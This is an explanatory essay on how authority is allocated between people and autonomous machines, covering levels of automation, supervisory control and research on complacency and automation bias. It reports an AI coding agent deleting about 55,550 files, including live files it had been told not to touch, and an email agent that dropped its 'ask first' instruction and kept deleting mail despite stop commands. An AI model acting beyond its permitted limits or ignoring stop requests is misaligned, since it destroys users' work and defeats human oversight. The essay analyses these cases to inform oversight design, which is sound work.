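# Who is in control when people and autonomous machines share the work: allocating, handing over and contesting authority

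## What does it mean for a person or a machine to have authority?

When a person and an autonomous machine work on the same task, someone has to decide which of them may act, which may overrule the other, and when control passes between them. Engineers and psychologists have studied this for decades in aircraft, robots, cars and weapons. A pilot and an autopilot share an aircraft's control surfaces, and a programmer and an AI agent (an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages) share a set of files. Either party can change what they share, and problems start when their changes conflict or when each assumes the other is looking after it.

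In September 2026 a software developer reported losing 48,218 working files in 103 seconds to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* carried the story, which rests on the developer's own Reddit post, since deleted. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more detail. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its repairs on the copies, and leave the live originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent mistook the junctions for ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was meant to delete. It then messaged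 the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. The deletion also destroyed the saved versions in the project's Git repository, which a programmer would normally use to restore lost work.

Who could act on the live files, who could have stopped the deletion, and who knew about it? The developer had instructed the agent not to act on the files, but it was able to do so anyway. The developer learned of the deletion only after it was over.

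### Authority is not autonomy

Autonomy, a machine's ability to decide and act without a person's help, explains only part of this. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, reserve the word for machines that assess a situation, plan and decide for themselves. On their account, a cruise missile is merely automatic, because people made all the choices before launch. Claude Code does qualify as autonomous, since it worked out for itself how to clear the old test copy. Authority concerns what a machine can do against somebody else's wishes, which its autonomy alone does not determine.

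Autonomy and authority can vary separately. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes software agents that generate their own courses of action but remain subordinate to a human supervisor, much as a soldier is to a commander. These agents have a good deal of autonomy but little authority. The time lock on a bank vault makes no decisions, but it has authority over the manager, who cannot override it before morning.

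Tessier and Dehais define authority as a relation between two agents, either of which may be a person or a machine. Agent X has authority over a resource R with respect to agent Y if X can control R to the detriment of Y. A resource can be almost anything a task needs. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, include physical objects, energy, permissions, information and tasks. Because authority is relative to another agent, it has to be worked out for each pair. For example, a developer may be able to take a file away from a coding agent but not from the company's system administrator.

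X's hold on the resource comes in three grades:

- **Access.** X can use R to reach a goal, but if Y already has R, X must wait.
- **Pre-emptability.** X can use R as soon as X needs it, taking it from Y if necessary.
- **Control guarantee.** Once X controls R, Y cannot take it away.

An autopilot climbing to a set altitude controls the aircraft's control surfaces, and the crew can disconnect it and take them over. So the autopilot has access and the crew has pre-emptability. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, work through the combinations that a pair of agents can be in:

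| X has | Y has | Who can take R from whom | Who has a control guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Neither; each waits for the other to finish | Both, while holding R |
| Access | Pre-emptability | Y from X | Y |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each from the other, without end | Neither |
| No access | Pre-emptability | X never holds R | Y |

The last column shows that one agent's gain is the other's loss, because X has a guarantee exactly when Y lacks pre-emptability. If both start with access only and a designer then gives Y the power to seize the resource, X loses its guarantee of finishing what it started. If X then gets the same power, Y loses its guarantee too. No design can let a user interrupt an agent at any moment and also guarantee that the agent can finish. Tessier and Dehais regard access on both sides as cooperation and pre-emptability on both sides as competition,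 which can make the whole system inefficient or dangerous as the two agents keep taking the resource from each other.

### A power to interrupt that comes too late

On paper, the developer and Claude Code were in the second row of the table. The agent had access to the live files, and the instruction to leave them alone did not technically restrict that access. The developer had pre-emptability because a person at the keyboard can end a running program.

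But pre-emption takes time, because the person has to notice the act, understand that it is wrong, and get a stop command through. If this takes longer than the act itself, and the act cannot be undone, the power to interrupt does not help. Assuming an even pace, the agent was deleting roughly 470 live files a second, so a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700. In practice, the agent had a control guarantee that nobody had decided to give it.

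Designers sometimes arrange this on purpose. Barnes and colleagues cite missile defence, where an operator can override the automatic system until a critical time limit, after which it acts by itself. As in the developer's case, the person then loses pre-emptability and the machine has a guarantee. But the engineers chose the moment in advance and could tell the operator when it would come. The developer had no warning and no reason to think the eleventh job differed from the previous ten.

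In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw started deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to ask before acting. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, a step that shortens the record of a conversation so that it fits into the model's limited working memory.

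Yue noticed in time, but her stop commands had no effect. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces her account that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it and kill its processes there. So she had pre-emptability only at one machine in her house. A message telling an agent to stop is a request, since the agent still has to act on it, while ending the process cuts off its access to the inbox whatever the agent does. The order to ask first had the same weakness as the developer's order to leave the live files alone. It existed only in the agent's own record of its instructions, and once it was lost from that record, nothing else prevented the agent from acting on the mail.

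### Supervising, and changing how much the machine does alone

Yue and the developer were both using supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while the machine carries out the details. This is a compromise between manual control and full autonomy. According to Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, people usually trust manual control, but it loads the operator with work, while full autonomy is often less reliable in an uncertain environment.

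Tessier and Dehais give three reasons for keeping a person in the arrangement: algorithms cannot cope with situations outside their design, a human being must make some decisions (in war, for instance), and the operator must be able to take over. The first reason is weaker than it was in 2012. AI agents now handle many situations that no programmer foresaw, and Claude Code misread the junctions and carried on at full speed rather than stopping. That arguably makes supervision more necessary, but it also makes it harder, because the machine gives no sign that it has reached the limit of its competence. The third reason is closer to a requirement than an argument, and the 103 seconds show how easily a system can fail to meet it. Tessier and Dehais themselves complain that designers often treat the operator as an infallible last resort.

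A supervisor may also want the machine to do more or less on its own. Engineers have put the possible settings on scales from fully manual to fully automatic. Who may change the setting during the work is a separate question. Tessier and Dehais find three answers in the literature, which they call initiative modes.

Under adaptive autonomy, only the machine changes its own degree of autonomy. A robot that carries on alone until it meets a problem and then asks for help works this way. Designers can define its behaviour well for situations they have identified, and it can react faster than a person could make it react. The drawback is serious, though. The operator cannot take over at will, even when convinced that the machine is doing the wrong thing. (Barnes and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for systems that take over functions in an overload or emergency on terms that the operator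 agreed to before the mission. The person there does have a say, but has to exercise it early.)

With adjustable autonomy, only the person decides who has control. The operator can study the situation, anticipate problems and take control before they occur. But performance drops when the operator reacts slowly or wrongly.

With mixed initiative, either the person or the machine may change who does what, so each can contribute what it is good at. Tessier and Dehais think it looks like the best approach, provided that designers tune it properly. The tuning is difficult. One design they review gives each task to whichever of the two has the better statistical record, but a record averaged over very different situations is a poor guide to the current one. Another detects when the robot's decision differs from the operator's but has no rule for which should prevail. Mixed initiative needs such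 a rule to settle disagreements, and the rule is itself an allocation of authority.

Yue intended her arrangement to be adjustable autonomy. She had set the agent to ask, and only she was supposed to relax that requirement. The agent became more autonomous when a memory-saving step dropped a line of text. Neither Yue nor the agent chose this change, so it fits none of the three modes.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

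Researchers connected with HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars and trucks, distinguished authority from ability, control and responsibility. Ability is having the means, skill and time to perceive what is going on, choose a fitting action and carry it out. Control is actually steering events towards the state one prefers, which normally takes a continuing loop of perceiving, choosing and acting. Responsibility is a duty that someone has beforehand and has to answer for afterwards. They defined authority by what an actor may do, whereas Tessier and Dehais defined it by what an actor can do. "Permission" would be a clearer word for the HAVEit sense. The accident with Claude Code happened because it was able to delete the live files even though it had no permission to touch them.

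The HAVEit researchers also distinguished the authority to control from the authority to change who is in control. The initiative modes are different ways of assigning this second kind of authority.

Their main demand is that the four be consistent. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, and whoever has more of the control should carry more of the responsibility. As a rule of thumb:

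responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The file deletion violates this principle for both the agent and the developer. The agent could delete a folder but could not reliably tell a folder from a pointer, so its power over the files exceeded its ability. The developer was still responsible but could not intervene in time. Commenters on Reddit also blamed the developer, InternetUA reports, mainly for giving an agent access to working files without keeping a copy on a remote server. They have a point, since the developer could have kept a remote copy but could not have reacted within ten seconds.

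Designers sometimes break the rule knowingly. In one HAVEit scenario, an emergency develops too fast for the driver, so the automation takes over and resolves it. The driver keeps the right to take back control, even though they can't use it well at that moment. The designers accepted this inconsistency because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

### Knowing enough to intervene

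Ability depends on what a person knows. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For someone who supervises a machine, this includes knowing what the machine can do, what it is doing and what it might do next.

Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to the control loop. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot complete the cycle without them, for instance because it needs their approval. A person is on the loop when the machine runs the cycle itself while they watch and can step in. A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow the process well enough to intervene.

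The first two terms describe an arrangement and the third describes a person's condition, so someone assigned to be on the loop can actually be out of it. Tessier and Dehais mention an autopilot that has disconnected without the crew realising, so that nobody is flying. Mercier and colleagues give the same case as an example of a moment when no agent has authority any more. In an experiment they ran, most operators kept steering a robot towards their own goal after it had begun to pursue another. The developer was also only nominally on the loop, and learned of the deletion from the agent's message after it had finished. Yue saw her agent's deletion under way, so running to the computer was still of some use.

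## How is the division of work between people and machines graded?

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of air traffic control, in which he and his co-authors asked which jobs should go to people and which to machines. They answered with eleven comparisons, reproduced word for word in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). People seemed better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

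Many engineers took the list as a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and his colleagues had warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and the list is now out of date. Machines overtook people at storing information long ago, and AI agents now improvise and reason inductively, so the same rule would leave people with far less to do today than in 1951.

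De Winter and Dodou defend the list as an explanation of what engineers automate, not as a method for deciding what to automate. They argue that performance mainly drives these choices, and that the list captures this in a way that more elaborate models do not. Two critics they discuss, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, object that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because automating one job changes what the person then has to do. Both points seem right. Performance does explain why a developer has a coding agent clear old folders. But using the agent creates the job of supervising it, which the list does not include. The list also does not cover who may stop whom. For example, a user may want to be asked before an agent deletes a folder, no matter how well it does the task.

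### Where consent turns into a veto

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. An operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut, start the sequence with a button, and take over again by pulling on the control stick. The person and the machine each did part of the work, so Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation to describe how it was divided. The table paraphrases the version that became standard, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

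| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows it or not |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Consents or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Objects in time |
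| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Waits to hear, perhaps in vain |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

At level 5, which engineers call management by consent, the machine acts only if the person approves, so it does nothing if the person is asleep, distracted or busy. At level 6, management by exception, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action. The veto is formally removed at level 7, but it can be lost in practice before then if the veto period is too short for the person to use.

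The ten levels measure three different things. From 2 to 4 the computer does more of the choosing, from 5 to 7 the person loses the power to prevent the action, and from 7 to 10 the person learns less about it. A designer could vary these independently. For example, an agent might ask permission for every command but never mention the alternatives it rejected, and the label "level 5" wouldn't show that.

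The levels also don't show whether an action can be undone. A person who hears about a change afterwards can restore an edited document but cannot unsend an email, so Level 7 may be acceptable for the document but reckless for the email. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the design of the interaction, from whether the action can be undone, which depends on the tools and on how hard it is to reverse in practice.

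### Grading each stage of the work

Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. They recommend choosing the levels by first considering how the automation would affect human performance, and then factors such as the automation's reliability and the harm a wrong action would do.

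Take a programmer who asks a coding agent to find out why a website has begun rejecting valid passwords.

- **Gathering information.** The agent decides which files and error logs to read and reads them without asking. The programmer can look up what it read, so this is about level 8.
- **Analysing it.** The agent works out that last week's update changed how the site handles accented letters, and reports this. The programmer did none of the analysis, but can check it.
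- **Choosing an action.** The agent proposes one repair, which the programmer is free to ignore. That is level 4.
- **Carrying it out.** The agent edits the file once the programmer approves (level 5). It runs the tests unasked and reports the results (level 7), but only the programmer can put the new version on the live site (level 1).

One number isn't enough to grade this agent, since the last stage alone needs three. The programmer's approval also depends on the earlier stages. If the agent never opened a second program that relies on the old password check, the proposed edit will look correct, and the programmer will refuse it only if they know about that program from another source.

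The deletion of the developer's live files shows the same weakness. Claude Code was right in deciding to clear out the old test copy but wrong in its analysis of what the copy contained. If it had asked "May I delete the old test copy?", the developer would probably have agreed. Consent at the third stage offers little protection against a mistake at the second, unless the request reveals the mistake.

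### Scales for cars, aircraft and AI agents

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation by who does the driving and who is the backup. The levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a person could. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. At level 4 the car also drives itself in certain conditions, but it must be able to manage there even if nobody takes over.

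The levels do not grade authority. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that the 2016 edition of the scale leaves out systems such as automated emergency braking, which act on the car's motion only briefly. A car whose only automation is emergency braking therefore belongs at the bottom of the scale, although it can brake against the driver's wishes.

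The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the word "authority" in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which sorts AI into three levels with two classes each, partly by the four stages. Class 1A covers AI that helps with gathering and analysing information, and 1B covers AI that supports decisions. In 2A the system carries out decisions under a person's direction, and in 2B it decides and acts while a person supervises. The person keeps full authority up to 2A and partial authority in 2B. In 3A the person steps in only when alerted, and in 3B nobody supervises. EASA defines authority as the ability to decide without another's approval. But under Tessier and Dehais's definition, a system that needs no approval but that the crew can interrupt at any moment has only access, the weakest grade.

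For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the role left to the user. They imagine the same agent, with the same tools, receiving the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

1. As an **operator**, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
2. As a **collaborator**, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time.
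3. As a **consultant**, the user gives opinions on a plan that the agent makes and carries out. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it needs something it cannot get alone, such as a password, or a signature on a consequential action.
5. As an **observer**, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

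Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the agent is equally capable at every level of their scale. They use "autonomy" to mean how far a designer intends the agent to work without its user. The user loses the most authority in the middle of the scale, between collaborator and consultant, by giving up the ability to take over directly. Even an observer can pre-empt the agent, though only by switching it off. Summer Yue meant to be an approver, but became an observer when her email agent lost her instruction.

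Feng and colleagues also propose a way to check an agent's level. A tester first runs the agent without a user, then adds approvals, then advice, until it succeeds often enough. The least user involvement it needs to reach that point determines its level. This test would expose an agent that asks for approval but continues without waiting for an answer, because it would succeed without a user.

Other scales for agents measure different things. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has five levels of "allowed autonomy", which reflect how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on for an agent. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, uses the Human Agency Scale, which runs from tasks that AI handles alone to tasks that AI cannot do without continuous human involvement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI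 companies report automation levels from AL0 to AL5 for each kind of AI research task.

| Scale | Steps | What receives a grade | What changes along the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 10 | One decision | Who chooses, who can prevent the action, who learns of it |
| SAE | 6 | A car's driving system | Who drives, who is the backup, and where |
| EASA | 6 classes | An aviation application | Which stages the AI performs and how closely a person directs it |
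| Feng and colleagues | 5 | An agent's whole task | The role designed for the user |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | 5 | An organisation's use of an agent | What the organisation will answer for |
| Human Agency Scale | 5 | A task | How much human involvement it needs |
| AL0–AL5 | 6 | A kind of AI research task | How autonomously agents carry it out |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one where the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, where the roles describe the user, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A "level 3 agent" can therefore be an equal partner on the first scale or the one in charge on the second.

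### Do the scales help designers?

A scale lists levels of autonomy but gives no rule for switching between them. For example, in the scale from *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an agent at level 3 decides for itself when to hand control back to a person, but the label doesn't specify when it should.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a single line from human control to full automation makes designers think that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes two separate axes, one for each, and wants most designs to be high on both. Surgical robots, for instance, are automated, yet they let surgeons make more precise incisions than they could by hand. He accepts that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, must act without human control because there is no time for it.

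Whether he is right depends on what "control" covers. The surgeon and the robot can both contribute more over a whole operation because each controls different things. But when both need the same resource at the same moment, any control guaranteed to the robot is lost to the surgeon. A single number for the whole system doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

Shneiderman also gives examples of machines that overrule people. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a sensor in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. None of the ten levels describes this arrangement, in which the person starts an action and the machine can veto it. The 2003 human factors standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises against automation that can veto a user's actions, unless the user has too little time to decide.

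Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich object that levels hide how the parties depend on each other. They want designers to ask, for each part of the work, who can do it, who can help, and what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. Suppose a programmer and an agent are editing the same program. If neither can see the other's unsaved changes, each may undo the other's work, and lowering the agent's level by one will not fix this. Shneiderman disagrees with their view of the machine as a partner, insisting that computers are not teammates and should simply support what people do.

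Some engineers have tried levels and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA report on several airlines that began with strict definitions of levels for their pilots. The airlines found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other systems on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit any ordered scale, so they let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody did.

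Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt the science. Many predictions about levels of automation rest on Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 experiments, only four of which used participants other than students. When Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own study of licensed nuclear operators, they found no consistent relation between the level of automation and how people performed. This is a good reason not to rely on the predictions in a control room, but it does not refute them, because five very different experiments are too few and the method counts any difference that is not statistically significant as zero.

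Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers such critics by defending a trade-off. He combines levels and stages into a degree of automation, which rises when a designer raises the level or automates a later stage. The prediction, as given in slides published by NASA, is that a higher degree brings greater benefits while the automation works and greater problems when it fails, though making the machine's workings visible to the operator can reduce those problems. Wickens argues that designers can simplify or elaborate this model as needed.

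The trade-off is useful, but we cannot use it to rank every pair of designs. An agent that does everything another agent does, and also acts without approval, clearly has the higher degree. The ranking is unclear when one agent diagnoses faults entirely by itself but asks before each repair, and another leaves the diagnosis to the programmer but repairs without asking. The first is more automated in diagnosis and the second in repair, and nobody has established how many steps at one stage equal one step at another. Sheridan himself doubts that such choices can become a science. In a 2017 debate that EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises, he wrote that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

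So a level is a poor basis for choosing a design or predicting how people will cope with it. Using levels to sort agents by risk is also doubtful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels, which is sensible as a first pass. But Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

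Scales are better for stating an arrangement precisely enough that someone else can check it. "A person oversees the agent" could mean consent, a veto or a report afterwards, and a speaker using the ten levels has to choose one. Scales work best when the grade applies to something small. Anthropic has published automation levels for its AI research as overall shares, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that such totals can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Likewise, "the user approves" is too vague to describe everything a single coding agent does, but a tester can try to break the rule that "the user approves every deletion outside the test folder".

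## What happens to people when machines do more of the work?

Requiring the user to approve every deletion helps only if the user can tell a safe deletion from a dangerous one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can erode this kind of ability. She was writing mainly about process plants, where operators had once adjusted flows and temperatures by hand and now mostly watched a computer do it.

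Designers often think of operators as unreliable, she wrote, and automate as much of the job as they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Usually they have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant from one output level to another smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may control it like a beginner. Yet operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because they mostly do so when something is already wrong.

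Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time. Similarly, a programmer who has to repair a program halfway through an agent's changes must first find out what the agent has changed.

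Watching a machine is also hard, because people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens, however motivated they are. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controllers can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

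Her most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that those decisions are right. She called this an impossible task, which goes too far where checking is easier than doing. A programmer cannot follow an agent as it writes a thousand lines of code, but can run the code and see whether the website now accepts the password. However, such a test covers only what somebody thought to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

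Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning and observation. Psychologists have since tested parts of it, and they distinguish complacency, automation bias and loss of skill.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experiment to show that it affects performance. Participants did several tasks at once, including watching for failures of an automatic system. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were detecting far fewer of its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well with either system.

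A follow-up study tested twelve people over four half-hour sessions. The automation was 87.5% reliable throughout for six people and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. The people with constant reliability again monitored the automation poorly, even though its display was now in the middle of the screen, so people in the earlier study hadn't missed failures just because the display was off to one side.

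People with nothing else to do monitored well in these experiments, but failures were fairly common. The results don't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which applies when almost nothing happens. People also tend to miss a machine's first failure and do better on later ones. Most experiments include many failures, so they may understate how badly people watch a machine that rarely fails. For example, the developer who lost 48,218 files had seen ten jobs go without trouble before the eleventh.

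Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and half also had a computer aid that was usually correct. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students with only the gauges responded to 97% of those events. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed the advice 65% of the time.

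People who supervise machines can become complacent and attend to something else. They can also show automation bias, accepting the machine's answer without weighing the evidence, even though they may be paying attention to the decision. A programmer who answers emails while an agent works risks complacency, and one who reads "all tests passed" and approves the change without opening it shows automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that the two overlap, since both depend on where people direct their attention. It found both in experts as well as novices. Practice alone does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so a line under the chat window telling users to check the answer probably won't help much.

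### Eighteen experiments on a trade-off

If automation has these effects, more of it might make them worse. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

They first ranked the designs within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at rank 0. Every design could be ranked because no experiment compared a highly automated early stage with a slightly automated later one. They then ranked the same designs by how well people performed with them, treating two designs as tied if the difference in performance was not statistically significant.

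A rank correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. The one they used, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of designs. If there are no ties, it is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares four designs, which makes six pairs. If the more automated design gives better performance in five pairs and worse in one, τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A value of +1 means that every step up in automation improved performance, −1 means that every step made it worse, and 0 means no consistent direction. The formula needs an adjustment for ties.

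Tau measures the consistency of an effect and ignores its size. If each step up in automation saves one second, tau is +1, and it is still +1 if each step saves an hour. The averages were:

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
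| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |

The first result is solid, but the others are weaker, and the workload result falls just short of statistical significance. Five experiments found that more automation reduced situation awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. They found no middle level below which automation brings benefits without drawbacks. The step from automation that analyses information to automation that selects an action seems to matter more than others. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of this step, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90.

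Their explanation is that people who have to choose an action themselves must think about the situation, so they are better prepared when the automation stops. This is plausible, and it suggests that an agent should sometimes report what it has found and let the programmer choose the repair. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin group that led the meta-analysis.

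These numbers are also hard to apply to AI agents, because "after the automation fails" here means that the automation has broken down completely and a person has to do the task by hand. When Claude Code deleted the developer's files, it kept working, quickly and wrongly, and the person had to notice. The situation awareness result is closer to this case because it includes experiments that counted how often people followed bad advice or missed what the machine had not flagged, but it is also one of the weaker results.

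### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Most of the 18 experiments had students do laboratory tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear control room.

Eight crews used a computer system to work through operating procedures at four levels of automation, the lowest being manual. In each session, the crew spent about half an hour testing the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. One valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close another valve behind it. Later disturbances, including an automatic shutdown of the reactor, caused the same fault again while the crew was dealing with other problems.

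The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the prediction. Their workload and their handling of the fault did not change measurably. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an earlier experiment that fits half of the trade-off. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers working alone, so that experiment too provides little evidence about crews.

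Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that the nuclear study had not tested their claim, which was about what happens when the automation itself fails. In the simulator, a valve failed while the computer system that guided the crew through the procedures kept working. A better support system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference.

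They also had doubts about the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various readings were. A crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They pointed out that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. With more automation, the crews reported more difficulty working with the system and staying in the loop.

The objection about the valve is weaker than it first appears. Because the valve was stuck, the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met, and the automation could not continue. To the crew, this would look much like an automation failure, even if engineers call it something else. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define "automation failure" too narrowly. In real accidents, the software often does what its designers intended, but with a bad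 sensor reading or in a situation they did not foresee.

Fifteen commentaries followed. Even a critic who sided with Wickens and colleagues on most other points accepted that the valve fault was realistic. Others agreed that experiments rely too much on sudden, unexplained breakdowns. But the critics objected to the small sample and argued that crews would have expected trouble after the first scenario. They also said a questionnaire at the end of a session might measure what operators had worked out by then rather than what they knew when the fault occurred.

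Jamieson and Skraaning replied that many crews failed to find the solution, or to apply it again, even when they had met the fault before. They had also reanalysed their results with data from two more scenarios, which they calculated gave the test a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no effect of automation on fault handling or response times. They gave less weight to the operators' ratings, which might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system.

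The complaint about sample size is therefore much weaker now, but routine work still hasn't been measured, and the awareness measure remains doubtful. The critics also cite a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, in more than half of which the crew had lost track of what was happening. Pilots also make mode errors, acting as if the automation were in a different mode. The list shows that professionals can lose track, but not that this happens more often with more automation, because it leaves out all the flights on which crews coped.

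The trade-off is reasonably well supported for simple tasks but unproven for trained crews doing complex work. An experiment that could settle the question would need professionals, several degrees of automation, a measure of routine work, and a support system that sometimes gives wrong advice. Many users of AI agents fall between these two cases. They may be experts in their own field, but they have far less training in supervising the machine than a reactor crew does, and no fixed procedures to follow.

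### Losing skills and never learning them

None of this tests Bainbridge's claim that skills fade over months and years. Jamieson and Skraaning observe that students can learn typical laboratory tasks in a few hours, which leaves them little expertise to lose. Recovering a lost skill takes practice, whereas complacency can end as soon as someone starts paying attention again.

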